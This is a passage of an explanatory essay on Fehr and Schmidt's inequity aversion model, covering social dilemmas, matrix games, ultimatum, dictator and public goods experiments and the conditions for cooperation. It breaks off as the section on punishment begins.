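# Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, and why matrix games struggle to explain sustained human cooperation

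## Social dilemmas, matrix games and the puzzle of lasting cooperation

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to bring it closer to the payoffs of others. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed this idea as a simple formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They used it to explain why people share fairly in some laboratory experiments, free-ride in others, and cooperate almost fully once they can punish free riders. The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's payoff depends partly on what others do. Fehr and Schmidt applied it to short games with known payoffs. But people also cooperate for decades or centuries while sharing resources that wear down with use, and it is much less clear that a model of payoffs in a short game can explain that.

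The farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, is a well-documented case. Rain is scarce there, so the farms depend on canals from the Turia River. On 29 May 1435, according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), 84 farmers who drew on two of these canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Farmers in the region have met to revise such rules ever since. When water is low, as it usually is, it passes down each canal from farm to farm in a set order. Each farmer in turn opens his gate and takes what his crops need while the farmers further down wait.

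Farmers waiting for their turn were tempted to steal water. Ostrom notes that in a dry season stolen water might save an entire crop, and the penalties were light. Fine books from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, a nearby district with a similar system, and they record fines of a few pennies at most. Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. With about 1,000 households and a rotation of about two weeks, farmers had some 25,000 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 cases, or 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, and the length of the rotation is an assumption. But even if the true number of thefts were four times higher, farmers would have resisted about 97% of the time.

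Peris Albentosa (2026), in *Guerres per aigua en la histórica valenciana*, challenges the myth of peaceful Valencian irrigation with a long record of disputes, riots and military interventions. Ostrom also describes fights among farmers and between farmers and their own officials. The more modest fact to explain is that people with a strong reason to break a rule mostly kept it, and that the arrangement outlasted the quarrels.

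That is still puzzling if each farmer cares only about his own harvest. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. He adapts Garrett Hardin's example of herdsmen on a common pasture. Suppose ten herdsmen own one bull each, and the pasture can feed ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each but eleven to only 900 pounds each. A herdsman who adds the eleventh bull goes from one animal weighing 1,000 pounds to two weighing 1,800 pounds together, a gain of 800 pounds. The other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each, so the total weight of the herd falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. Each of them has a similar reason to add a bull, and if they all keep doing so, they ruin the pasture.

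A community can hire guards, as the Valencian farmers did, and fines change the payoffs. But somebody has to pay the guards or do the watching, and everyone along the canal benefits whether or not he has helped. A selfish farmer would leave that job to his neighbours too. Ostrom calls this a second-order dilemma, and because of it the guards alone don't explain the cooperation.

### Dilemmas written as tables

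Game theorists usually study such problems in a much simpler form, the matrix game, which is fully described by a table of payoffs. Each player picks an action without knowing what the others have picked, and the table lists what everyone receives for each combination of choices. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested people, held in separate cells, who must each decide whether to confess. In the table below, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

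| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 1.75 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 1.75 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0.75 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 0.25 either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. The same is true for player 2. Two players who follow their own interest therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 1.5 each by cooperating.

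Predictions based on dominance are strong because they assume so little about the players. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about how the other thinks. Many games have no dominant strategies. For those, game theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the table above, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either player could gain 0.25 by defecting. Other games have several equilibria, and the concept alone isn't enough to predict which one will occur.

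The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups, and it is the standard laboratory version of maintaining a canal. Each of n players starts with an endowment y and decides how much of it, gᵢ, to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally, so that every player receives an amount a, the marginal return, for each unit that anyone pays in. Player i ends up with

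payoff = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 1/n < a < 1.

The two limits on a create the dilemma. Because a is below 1, a player loses 1 − a on each unit they pay in, so paying in nothing is the dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about their own money. But the group receives n × a for each unit, which is more than 1 because a is above 1/n, so the group earns most when everybody pays in everything.

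The prisoner's dilemma above is the smallest case of this game. It has two players, each with an endowment of 1 and a marginal return of 0.75, who contribute either everything or nothing. If both contribute, each gets 1 − 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If neither does, each keeps 1. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 0.75 and the other player gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Defecting gains a player 1 − a = 0.25 whatever the other player does.

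Actual players sometimes follow the selfish prediction. Fehr and Schmidt collected results from 1,042 people who had played public goods games without punishment. They looked only at the final round, when players can no longer influence what others do later, and found that 73% contributed nothing. The share varied with the marginal return, a. In one pair of experiments, 83% gave nothing when a was 0.3, and 57% when it was 0.75. A purely selfish player would give nothing in both. The difference might mean that some people care about more than their own earnings, though a careless or confused contribution also costs less when a is high.

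Average contributions over whole games look much more cooperative. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games with 7,100 people and varied 14 design features, such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In their first wave of games without punishment, people contributed 73% of their endowment on average. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's figure only by coincidence, and the two don't conflict. Fehr and Schmidt counted people who gave nothing in the last round, while Alsobay and colleagues averaged contributions over all rounds, including games in which players could talk. Still, the high average shows that the dominant strategy alone is a poor predictor of what a group will do.

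### Threats and the order of moves

Research on fairness often uses two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a fixed sum with another person, who has no say.

Nash equilibrium is too permissive for the ultimatum game, in which the proposer moves before the responder. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below half, and the proposer offers half. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offered 10%, a responder who cares only about money would accept it, since refusing would leave them with nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the term "empty threat" for a plan like this,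 which a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium without empty threats, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. With selfish players, that leaves an offer of zero, or of the smallest coin, which the responder accepts. Yet in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, the great majority of offers lay between 40% and 50%, and responders often refused low ones.

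The same logic applies to costly punishment, which means paying to reduce someone else's payoff. If the players in a public goods game can punish one another after seeing who contributed, a selfish player never will, because the contributions have already been made and punishing would only cost money. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment deters no one, and selfish players are again predicted to contribute nothing. The threat is credible only if some people want to punish for its own sake, or if there is a later round in which punishing pays off.

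### One play, many plays and a changing environment

That second possibility depends on the setting, and there are three settings that discussions of cooperation tend to run together.

In the simplest case, a matrix game is played only once. The players choose their actions and receive their payoffs, with no earlier or later rounds to influence their choices.

In a repeated game, the same people play the same matrix game many times and can respond to earlier rounds. Research on the prisoner's dilemma began with such a game in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The pair did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash commented that this didn't show it would be irrational to defect in a single play. Nash also distinguished games with a known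 last round from games that might always continue. When the last round is known, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If the game might always continue, a player can threaten to stop cooperating for good after the first defection, and that threat can keep even selfish players cooperating if they care enough about later rounds.

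But the payoff table stays the same however long the game lasts. Two players who have defected 99 times may no longer trust each other, but they can still earn 1.5 each in round 100 by both cooperating, just as they could have in round 1.

In a fishery, by contrast, the fishers' choices change the game they are playing. If the boats take too many fish this year, fewer are left to breed, and next year even a careful crew will catch less. This is partly true of Valencia's canals as well, since farmers who skip maintenance have a worse canal next season. The river's level also changes, but mostly because of the weather. Researchers usually model such situations as Markov games, in which the players' actions affect a changing state and the state affects the payoffs.

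This third setting motivates a criticism by researchers at DeepMind, the AI company. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) write that models from behavioural economics can explain lasting human cooperation only for "unrealistic stateless matrix games". A matrix game played once is "stateless" because it is just a table of payoffs, with no history or changing environment. Repeating the game adds history but not a changing environment, so repetition addresses only part of the criticism.

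The wording is a little unfair to Fehr and Schmidt, who also analysed games with more than one stage, such as the ultimatum game and the public goods game with punishment. The term "matrix game" is defensible because any finite game of this kind can be written as a large table of complete plans, but a responder who sees a low offer is still reacting to something that has happened. The stronger part of the objection is that nothing in these games grows back, silts up or runs out.

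### Two questions about cooperation

The puzzle of the Valencian farmers thus has two parts: what preferences make people cooperate, and what keeps cooperation going over time.

The payoffs in a table are usually amounts of money, but people may want other things. Dawes gives the example that few of us would take $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend over $498 for each of us. Someone who feels that way about a fellow player can face a dilemma in money but not in terms of what they want. Inequity aversion is one proposal about what people want, in which a person's utility falls both when they earn less than others and when they earn more.

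People's preferences may not be enough to explain why cooperation lasts. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter in which the same people played in groups of four with and without the chance to punish one another. Cooperation fell steeply from round to round without punishment. When people could punish, it rose quickly, and in the last round roughly 80% contributed everything they had. It seems unlikely that their preferences differed between the two conditions, but they could punish one another in only one of them. Even in this experiment, each round began with a fresh endowment however badly the last one had gone, whereas farmers who neglect a canal start the next season with less water.

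## The utility function and what its two parameters mean

Fehr and Schmidt's model changes only what the players want. They still plan ahead and pick the best strategy they can find, as in standard game theory, but some of them dislike inequality as well as liking money. For a group of n players with payoffs x₁, x₂, … xₙ, Fehr and Schmidt write the utility of player i as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

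where each Σ runs over all the other players j, and where 0 ≤ βᵢ < 1 and βᵢ ≤ αᵢ.

The first term is player i's own payoff. The second is a penalty for earning less than others: the sum of the gaps between player i and everyone who earns more, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by αᵢ, the weight on disadvantageous inequality. The third term does the same for everyone who earns less, using βᵢ, the weight on advantageous inequality. The expression max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) equals the gap when player j is ahead and zero otherwise, so nobody counts in both sums. Each person has their own α and β, and a selfish person has zero for both.

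With two players the sums disappear and the formula becomes

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Suppose Ana earns $10, Ben earns $16 and Carla earns $4, and Ana has α = 1 and β = 0.6. Being $6 behind Ben lowers her utility by 1/2 × 6 = 3, and being $6 ahead of Carla lowers it by 0.6/2 × 6 = 1.8. Her utility is 10 − 3 − 1.8 = 5.2, so she would rather everyone earned $6.

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalty from growing just because the group is larger. If everyone else earns $5 more than Ana, she loses 5α whether there is one other person or nine.

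Ana cares only about gaps between her own earnings and other people's. If Ben and Carla earned $13 each, her penalty would be 1/2 × (3 + 3) = 3. It would also be 3 if Ben earned $16 and Carla $10, even though Ben and Carla would then earn different amounts. Fehr and Schmidt call this self-centred inequity aversion and adopt it for simplicity.

The formula also assumes that equal payoffs are fair and that people compare themselves with everyone in the game. Both assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns their roles at random, but they are harder to defend elsewhere. Fehr and Schmidt cite the economist Truman Bewley's finding that workers in non-union firms compare their pay only with that of others in the same firm. Someone applying the model to an irrigation canal would first have to decide whether a farmer compares himself with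 his immediate neighbours or with the whole district, and whether a farmer with twice the land is entitled to twice the water.

### What the parameters mean in dollars

β determines whether a person who is ahead would give a dollar to the poorer person. Giving it costs $1 but narrows the gap by $2, since one payoff falls and the other rises, and the narrower gap is worth 2β to the giver. Someone with β = 0.5 is therefore indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away, and someone with a higher β prefers to give it.

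When a person who is ahead throws away a dollar, the gap narrows by only $1, for a gain of β. A person with β = 1 would be willing to throw money away just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require β to be below 1. They also require β to be at least 0, even though they believe some people enjoy being ahead and have a negative β, because such people hardly affect the equilibria of the games they study.

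α determines how much a person who is behind would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff. Suppose they pay $1 to reduce it by r dollars. The gap shrinks by r − 1, which is worth α(r − 1) to them, so the payment is worthwhile if r is at least (1 + α)/α. A person with α = 1 will pay a dollar to take $2 from someone richer, and a person with α = 4 will pay a dollar to take just $1.25. α has no upper limit, but even an extremely envious person won't pay a dollar to take less than a dollar, because that would leave them further behind.

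The restriction β ≤ α means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. Fehr and Schmidt base it on a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and another person. People strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, though less strongly. Later experiments that measured both parameters directly found mixed support for the restriction.

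Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, rewrite the two-player model in a clearer form. In the 1999 notation, a person who is behind has utility (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ, and a person who is ahead has (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ. (Fehr and Charness reverse the sign of α, so envy is a negative number in their version.) The same person therefore puts negative weight on the other's payoff when behind and positive weight when ahead. Someone with both α and β above zero might pay to hurt a richer person and give money to a poorer one. Neither simple altruism nor simple spite can explain both behaviors.

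### Which offers a responder refuses

In the ultimatum game, let the sum of money be 1 and let s be the share offered to the responder. If s is below one half, accepting leaves the responder with s and the proposer with 1 − s, a gap of 1 − 2s. The responder's utility from accepting is

s − α(1 − 2s).

After a refusal neither player has anything, so there is no gap and the responder's utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, which means that s must be at least

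α / (1 + 2α).

A selfish responder, with α = 0, accepts any offer. As α increases, the smallest share a responder will accept rises quickly at first, to 20% of the sum when α is one third and 30% when α is 0.75, then levels off below 50%. Responders always accept offers of half or more, because they can remove an advantage only by destroying the whole sum, and with β below 1 they would lose more utility from giving up their share than they would gain from removing the inequality.

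A proposer's best offer depends on β. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, even if the responder has no say, because until the shares are equal, each dollar given away is worth more to him than a dollar kept. A proposer with β below 0.5 wants to keep as much as possible. If he knew the responder's α, he would offer exactly the responder's acceptance threshold. In the experiments he doesn't know it, so he must weigh the extra money he could keep by offering less against the risk that the responder refuses.

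### The assumed mix of people

To calculate the best offer, a proposer needs to know how common each kind of responder is. Fehr and Schmidt derived a distribution of types from the offers that responders refused in ultimatum experiments. Some responders in every experiment turned down offers close to half, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 10% of people have α = 4. A larger group seemed to insist on at least a third, others on at least a quarter, and the rest accepted almost anything.

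| α | Share of people | Smallest share the responder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 |

A proposer can use this table to calculate the expected utility of each offer, as the next table does for a sum of $10 and three values of β. Each figure is the probability that the responder accepts, multiplied by the proposer's utility from an accepted offer.

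| Offer | Chance of acceptance | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| $2.50 | 60% | 4.50 | 3.75 | 2.70 |
| $3.33 | 90% | **6.00** | 5.25 | 4.20 |
| $4.44 | 100% | 5.56 | **5.28** | 4.89 |
| $5.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

Even a completely selfish proposer offers a third of the money, because a lower offer is too likely to be rejected. A proposer with β = 0.25 offers $4.44, and one with β = 0.6 offers half.

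Fehr and Schmidt used similar reasoning to assign values of β from proposers' offers. About 40% of proposers in the experiments offered half the money, about 30% offered between 40% and 50%, and about 30% offered less than 40%. So they assumed that 40% of people have β = 0.6, 30% have β = 0.25 and 30% have β = 0.

The data constrain these numbers only loosely. Any β above 0.5 leads to an offer of half, so 0.9 would fit as well as 0.6. Any β between about 0.235 and 0.5 leads to an offer of four ninths. The chosen value of 0.25 is only just inside that range, and the table shows that the two best offers are worth almost the same to such a person, 5.28 and 5.25. Proposers' choices give information about β and responders' choices about α, but when each person plays only one role, researchers cannot tell which α goes with which β. Where the combination matters, Fehr and Schmidt assume that the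 most envious people are also the most guilt-prone. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later disputed how the distribution had been chosen and used, and Fehr and Schmidt (2010) replied in *On Inequity Aversion*.

In the ten sets of ultimatum games that Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, leaving out one without full data, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and 3.8% were below 20%. The model gives 70% and zero for the same ranges. But Fehr and Schmidt chose the parameter distribution to fit ultimatum data, so the agreement shows that the model can describe this game, and testing it requires other games.

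The model also fits responders less closely than proposers. With these types, 70% of people would refuse any offer below a quarter of the total. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006), a survey of the later evidence, reports that responders refuse offers below 20% only 40% to 60% of the time.

The amount of money at stake poses a further difficulty. Because the utility function is linear, multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies every utility by a thousand and changes no decision. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 should also refuse $2,000 out of $10,000. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, describe experiments in Slovakia in which the largest sums were worth three months' average wages. Average offers were 45% with the smallest stakes and 43% with the largest, but the refusal rate for offers below half fell from 26%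 to 14%. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, the highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20%, and responders refused only one of 24 offers.

The instructions in that experiment had nudged proposers towards low offers, so the offers are weak evidence of how proposers normally behave. The nudge made the experiment more informative about responders, though, because they received many low offers and accepted nearly all of them. The linear model can fit this result only if α falls when the stakes rise. This may not matter much for ordinary laboratory sums, but people who share water or fish often have a whole season's income at risk.

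### Why competition produces unequal results

A market experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in the United States, Slovenia, Israel and Japan is a harder test because the results look selfish. It resembles the ultimatum game, but nine proposers make offers to one responder at the same time. The responder can accept or refuse the highest offer. If the responder accepts, the winning proposer keeps what is left and the other eight get nothing. Within five or six rounds in each country, the responder was getting practically the whole sum.

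Fehr and Schmidt show that inequity-averse proposers competing in a market would bid exactly as selfish ones do, so such bidding isn't evidence that people in markets don't care about fairness. Take a proposer with α = 4 and β = 0.6, who is about as averse to inequality as anyone in their distribution. Suppose the sum is $10 and the best offer from his rivals is $6. If he offers less than $6, he gets nothing, while the responder gets $6 and the winning proposer gets $4. With nine other players, his utility is −4/9 × (6 + 4), or about −4.4. If he offers a cent more than $6, he keeps almost $4. He is still about $2 behind the responder, and he is now ahead of eight people with nothing, but his utility rises to roughly 1.

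A proposer can't make the outcome equal by holding back, because someone else will win anyway. He can only decide whether he is one of the people with nothing. Every proposer is in the same position, so whenever the top offer is below $10, someone will offer more. The bidding stops only when at least two proposers offer the full $10. At that point the winner has nothing either, and his utility is back at about −4.4. He intensely dislikes this outcome but can't change it alone.

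The same reasoning applies when one proposer faces several responders. If several accept, a random draw decides which of them gets the offer. Refusing a low offer punishes the proposer only if all the other responders refuse too, so once one of them is willing to accept any offer, the rest may as well accept. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere ran this game with five responders, and by the fifth and last round 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, a group of five has an 83% chance of containing at least one responder with α = 0. They consider this roughly consistent with the experiment, and it is, though proposers were still offering 15% on average when the model predicts zero. Offers had fallen in every round, so five rounds may have been too few for them to reach zero.

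Guilt is weaker in this game as well. Giving away a dollar narrows the gap by $2 when there is one responder, but it narrows the average gap by only $1.20 when there are five, because the proposer's lead shrinks by $2 over the recipient and by $1 over each of the other four. A proposer with β = 0.6 would offer half to a single responder, but here he keeps everything because each dollar given reduces his guilt by only 0.72.

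Fehr and Schmidt propose a variation that would separate their explanation from its rivals. The winning proposer in the first game could cancel the deal after the responder accepted it, leaving everyone with nothing. Neither a selfish proposer nor an altruistic one would ever do this. But a proposer with α = 4 and β = 0.6 who had won with an offer of $9 would have a utility of about −3.1, and would cancel to get back to zero. A responder who foresaw this might prefer an offer of $5 that was likely to stand. Whether one person acting alone can make the result more equal therefore matters more than whether people compete.

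### The dictator game and a repair

The model does badly in a much simpler game. A dictator who gives away a share s of the sum keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so the dictator's utility is

1 − s − β(1 − 2s).

Up to an equal split, each extra unit given changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1, however much the dictator has already given. The model therefore predicts that dictators give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, they are equally happy to give any amount up to half.

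Many dictators give an amount between nothing and half. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and the other 60% gave something in between. James Andreoni and John Miller found only about 20% in between, with roughly 40% giving nothing and 40% giving half. The assumed distribution of types implies that 60% give nothing and 40% give half, which is fairly close to Andreoni and Miller's result but far from Forsythe's.

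If 40% of people give half and the rest give nothing, the average gift is 20% of the sum, which is also the typical figure that Fehr and Charness report for dictator experiments. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem and think that the model worked very well.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this prediction, and they suggest making utility concave, rather than linear, in the amount by which a person is ahead. Each further dollar of advantage then hurts more than the one before. The first dollars a dictator gives away therefore relieve the most guilt, and the dictator stops giving when the next dollar would relieve too little guilt to be worth giving up.

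Suppose a dictator with $10 loses utility equal to 0.05 times the square of the gap between her payoff and the recipient's. If she keeps everything, her utility is 10 − 0.05 × 10² = 5. If she gives half, it is also 5, because there is no gap. If she gives $2.50, she keeps $7.50 and is $5 ahead, so her utility is 7.5 − 0.05 × 5² = 6.25, the highest she can reach.

Making the dislike of being ahead nonlinear is sensible, and Fehr and Schmidt argue that it leaves their main conclusions about the other games intact. But it makes the model harder to use, because one number no longer describes that dislike and a researcher has to choose the shape of the curve as well as its strength. In practice, "the Fehr-Schmidt model" usually means the linear version, which still has the known fault.

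### Comparing oneself with the average

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed another model of inequity aversion, ERC (equity, reciprocity and competition), at about the same time (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000). In ERC, people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, measured by their share of the group's total payoff. For any given payoff, a person's utility is highest when that share is exactly 1/n (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006). The model sets conditions on the shape of the utility function rather than giving a single formula with an α and a β.

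For two players, the models often give similar predictions. Without modification, Ockenfels and Bolton's curved utility function allows dictators to give amounts between nothing and half. It may also work better for large stakes, since Cooper and Kagel note that it predicts few refusals once even a small share is a lot of money. But the curve is flat at the top, so a person very close to an equal share loses almost nothing by getting slightly more than the other player. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the model therefore predicts that a dictator who always wants more money will never give exactly half, although a fifth or more of real dictators do.

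The difference is larger in groups. When Ana has $10, Ben $16 and Carla $4, Ana has exactly a third of the $30 total. She is satisfied with her share in Ockenfels and Bolton's model, but in Fehr and Schmidt's she envies Ben and feels guilty towards Carla. If Ana instead has $6, Ben $16 and Carla $2, she is below the average of $8. In Ockenfels and Bolton's model, she would like the others' total to fall, and does not care whether the money comes from Ben or from Carla, who is already poorer than she is.

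If one member of a group pays nothing into a common fund and the others pay in full, each contributor ends up with less than the average. Fehr and Schmidt argue that a contributor who cares only about the average could move closer to it just as well by punishing another contributor as by punishing the free rider. In their model, he compares himself with each member separately. He is level with the other contributors and behind only the free rider, so he has a reason to punish only the free rider.

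## How inequity aversion can make cooperation an equilibrium in a single play

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, inequity aversion matters only when the players' choices differ, since otherwise they earn the same. A lone defector earns 1.75 and the cooperator 0.75, so he is ahead by 1, which costs him β, and she is behind by 1, which costs her α. Written as utilities, the table becomes:

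| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75 − α₁, 1.75 − β₂ |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.75 − β₁, 0.75 − α₂ | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1.75 − β₁ by defecting, so he is willing to cooperate if β₁ is at least 0.25. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and at most 0.75 by cooperating, so he defects too, however much he dislikes inequality. When both players have a β of at least 0.25, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. The dilemma is then a coordination problem, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does.

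If one player is selfish (β = 0), cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. That player defects whatever the other does, and the other's best response is to defect as well.

Even two willing players may fail to cooperate if they don't know enough about each other. A player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least (0.25 + α)/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 0.6, that is 78%, and with α = 4 it is 92%. But in the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, 30% of people are selfish and will defect, so the chance that a stranger will cooperate is at most 70%. Two strangers from this population would therefore both defect, even if both were among the 40% with β = 0.6, who would cooperate if they were sure their partner would too.

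Expectations can therefore change what people do, which they couldn't if defecting were dominant. Fehr and Schmidt mention evidence that people cooperate more in a single prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter calls it the "community game" rather than the "Wall Street game". The payoffs are identical, but the friendlier name may make people more optimistic that the other player will cooperate.

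### When one player moves first

Cooperation is easier if player 2 sees player 1's choice before making her own, because then only player 2 has to care about inequality. If her β is above 0.25, she answers cooperation with cooperation, since 1.5 is more than 1.75 − β, and she answers defection with defection. Player 1 therefore gets 1.5 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates even if he is completely selfish.

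Player 1 usually can't be sure what kind of person he faces. If he is selfish, he gains by cooperating if the chance of a cooperative reply is above one third. In the assumed population, the 40% with β = 0.6 would reply cooperatively, so a selfish first mover cooperates. A first mover with α = 1 is hurt more by being exploited and would need a 71% chance, so he defects. The model therefore makes the odd prediction that selfish people will be more willing to cooperate first than people who care about fairness.

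Two experiments from the 1990s that Fehr and Schmidt cite give fairly strong support to the broader prediction that first movers cooperate more often than players who choose at the same time. Removing one player's uncertainty also seems to increase cooperation in repeated games. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* reports that moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate.

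Second movers provide a more direct test because they don't have to guess what the other person will do. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had 290 people play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 each. A second mover who defected on a cooperator got 600 in four of the games and 800 in the others, and left the first mover with between 20 and 180. Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, a second mover should return cooperation if her β is at least her gain from defecting divided by the resulting gap between the two players' payoffs. This threshold is between 0.17 and 0.24 in the games where defecting paid 600, and between 0.38 and 0.48 in those where it paid 800.

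As predicted, second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting gained them less and when it cost the first mover more, and over 70% changed their strategy at least once across the eight games. The model predicted the levels of cooperation less well. With the assumed distribution of types, 70% of second movers should cooperate conditionally when the temptation is 600 and 40% when it is 800, but the actual share ranged from 27% to 48%.

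Baader and colleagues point out that selfish people who sometimes choose at random could produce a similar pattern, so they ran a second experiment with 64 games per person, enough to estimate each person's randomness and concern for others separately. About two thirds of second movers put a clearly positive weight on the other player's payoff, which supports the idea that they cared about the other player, though not specifically about equality.

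### Why a few free riders can stop everyone contributing

The same reasoning extends to the public goods game, in which each of n players receives a units for every unit that any player contributes. Fehr and Schmidt analyze the version without punishment in Proposition 4.

A player who contributes one more unit gets a back, so she loses 1 − a in money. Everyone else also gets a, so she falls by one unit relative to each of them. If she was ahead of them all, this relieves her guilt by β, the most she can gain from the change in inequity. If a + β is below 1, that relief can't make up for the lost money, and she contributes nothing whatever the others do.

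A player with a higher β might contribute, but it depends on how many others don't. Suppose k players contribute nothing and everyone else contributes the same amount. If one contributor gives a unit less, three things change:

- She saves 1 − a in money.
- She is less far behind the k free riders, which is worth αk/(n − 1) to her.
- She moves ahead of the other n − k − 1 contributors, which costs her β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1).

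She keeps contributing only if the guilt at least cancels the two gains, which happens when

k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

The right-hand side is always less than a/2, because β is below 1 and no greater than α. So if k/(n − 1) is at least a/2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, however strongly the remaining players dislike inequality.

In a typical experiment with four players and a = 0.5, one free rider is enough to end cooperation, because free riders then make up 1/3 of each contributor's fellow players, which is more than a/2 = 1/4. If a contributor with α = 1 and β = 0.6 gives one unit less, she saves 0.50 and feels 0.33 less envy but 0.40 more guilt. She gains overall, so she will cut her contribution, and the others will do the same.

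The published proposition contains a small error that later caused a dispute. It requires k/(n − 1) to be strictly greater than a/2. This would exclude three five-player experiments by James Andreoni with a = 0.5, where a single free rider makes the two sides equal. The economist Avner Shaked argued that the result therefore failed for about 22% of the people in the data. In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2005) replied that the strict inequality was a misprint and, correctly, that their proof covers the equal case.

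A high α, meaning a strong dislike of being behind, makes cooperation harder in this game. Imagine ten players with a = 0.75, of whom one is selfish and nine have α = 1 and β = 0.6. The nine can keep contributing despite the free rider, because 1/9 is less than their limit of 0.35/1.6, or about 0.219. Now give one of the nine an α of 4. His limit falls to 0.35/4.6, or about 0.076, which is below 1/9, so he stops contributing. The other eight then face two people who give nothing, and 2/9, or about 0.222, is just above their limit, so they stop too.

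Cooperation also depends on the shape of the utility function. In the linear model, a player who contributes less than the others feels guilt at the full rate β from the first unit, whereas in Bolton and Ockenfels's model, the first small shortfall saves money and causes almost no guilt. Fehr and Schmidt note that complete free riding is the only equilibrium in that model, whatever the group size or marginal return.

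This creates a difficulty for the curved version of their model, which they suggested to fit behavior in the dictator game. A dictator who gives less than half must feel guilt at a rate below 0.5 when the payoffs are nearly equal, or he would have kept giving. But contributing to a public good with a = 0.5 requires a rate of at least 0.5 at that point. So in the curved model, people who give intermediate amounts as dictators can't sustain full contributions in most of these experiments, though those who give half still might.

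### How punishment changes the result

Now suppose that players can punish one another after contributing, and that taking one unit from someone costs the punisher c, which is less than 1. Fehr and Schmidt show in Proposition 5 that a few people can then keep a whole group contributing, even if everyone else is selfish.

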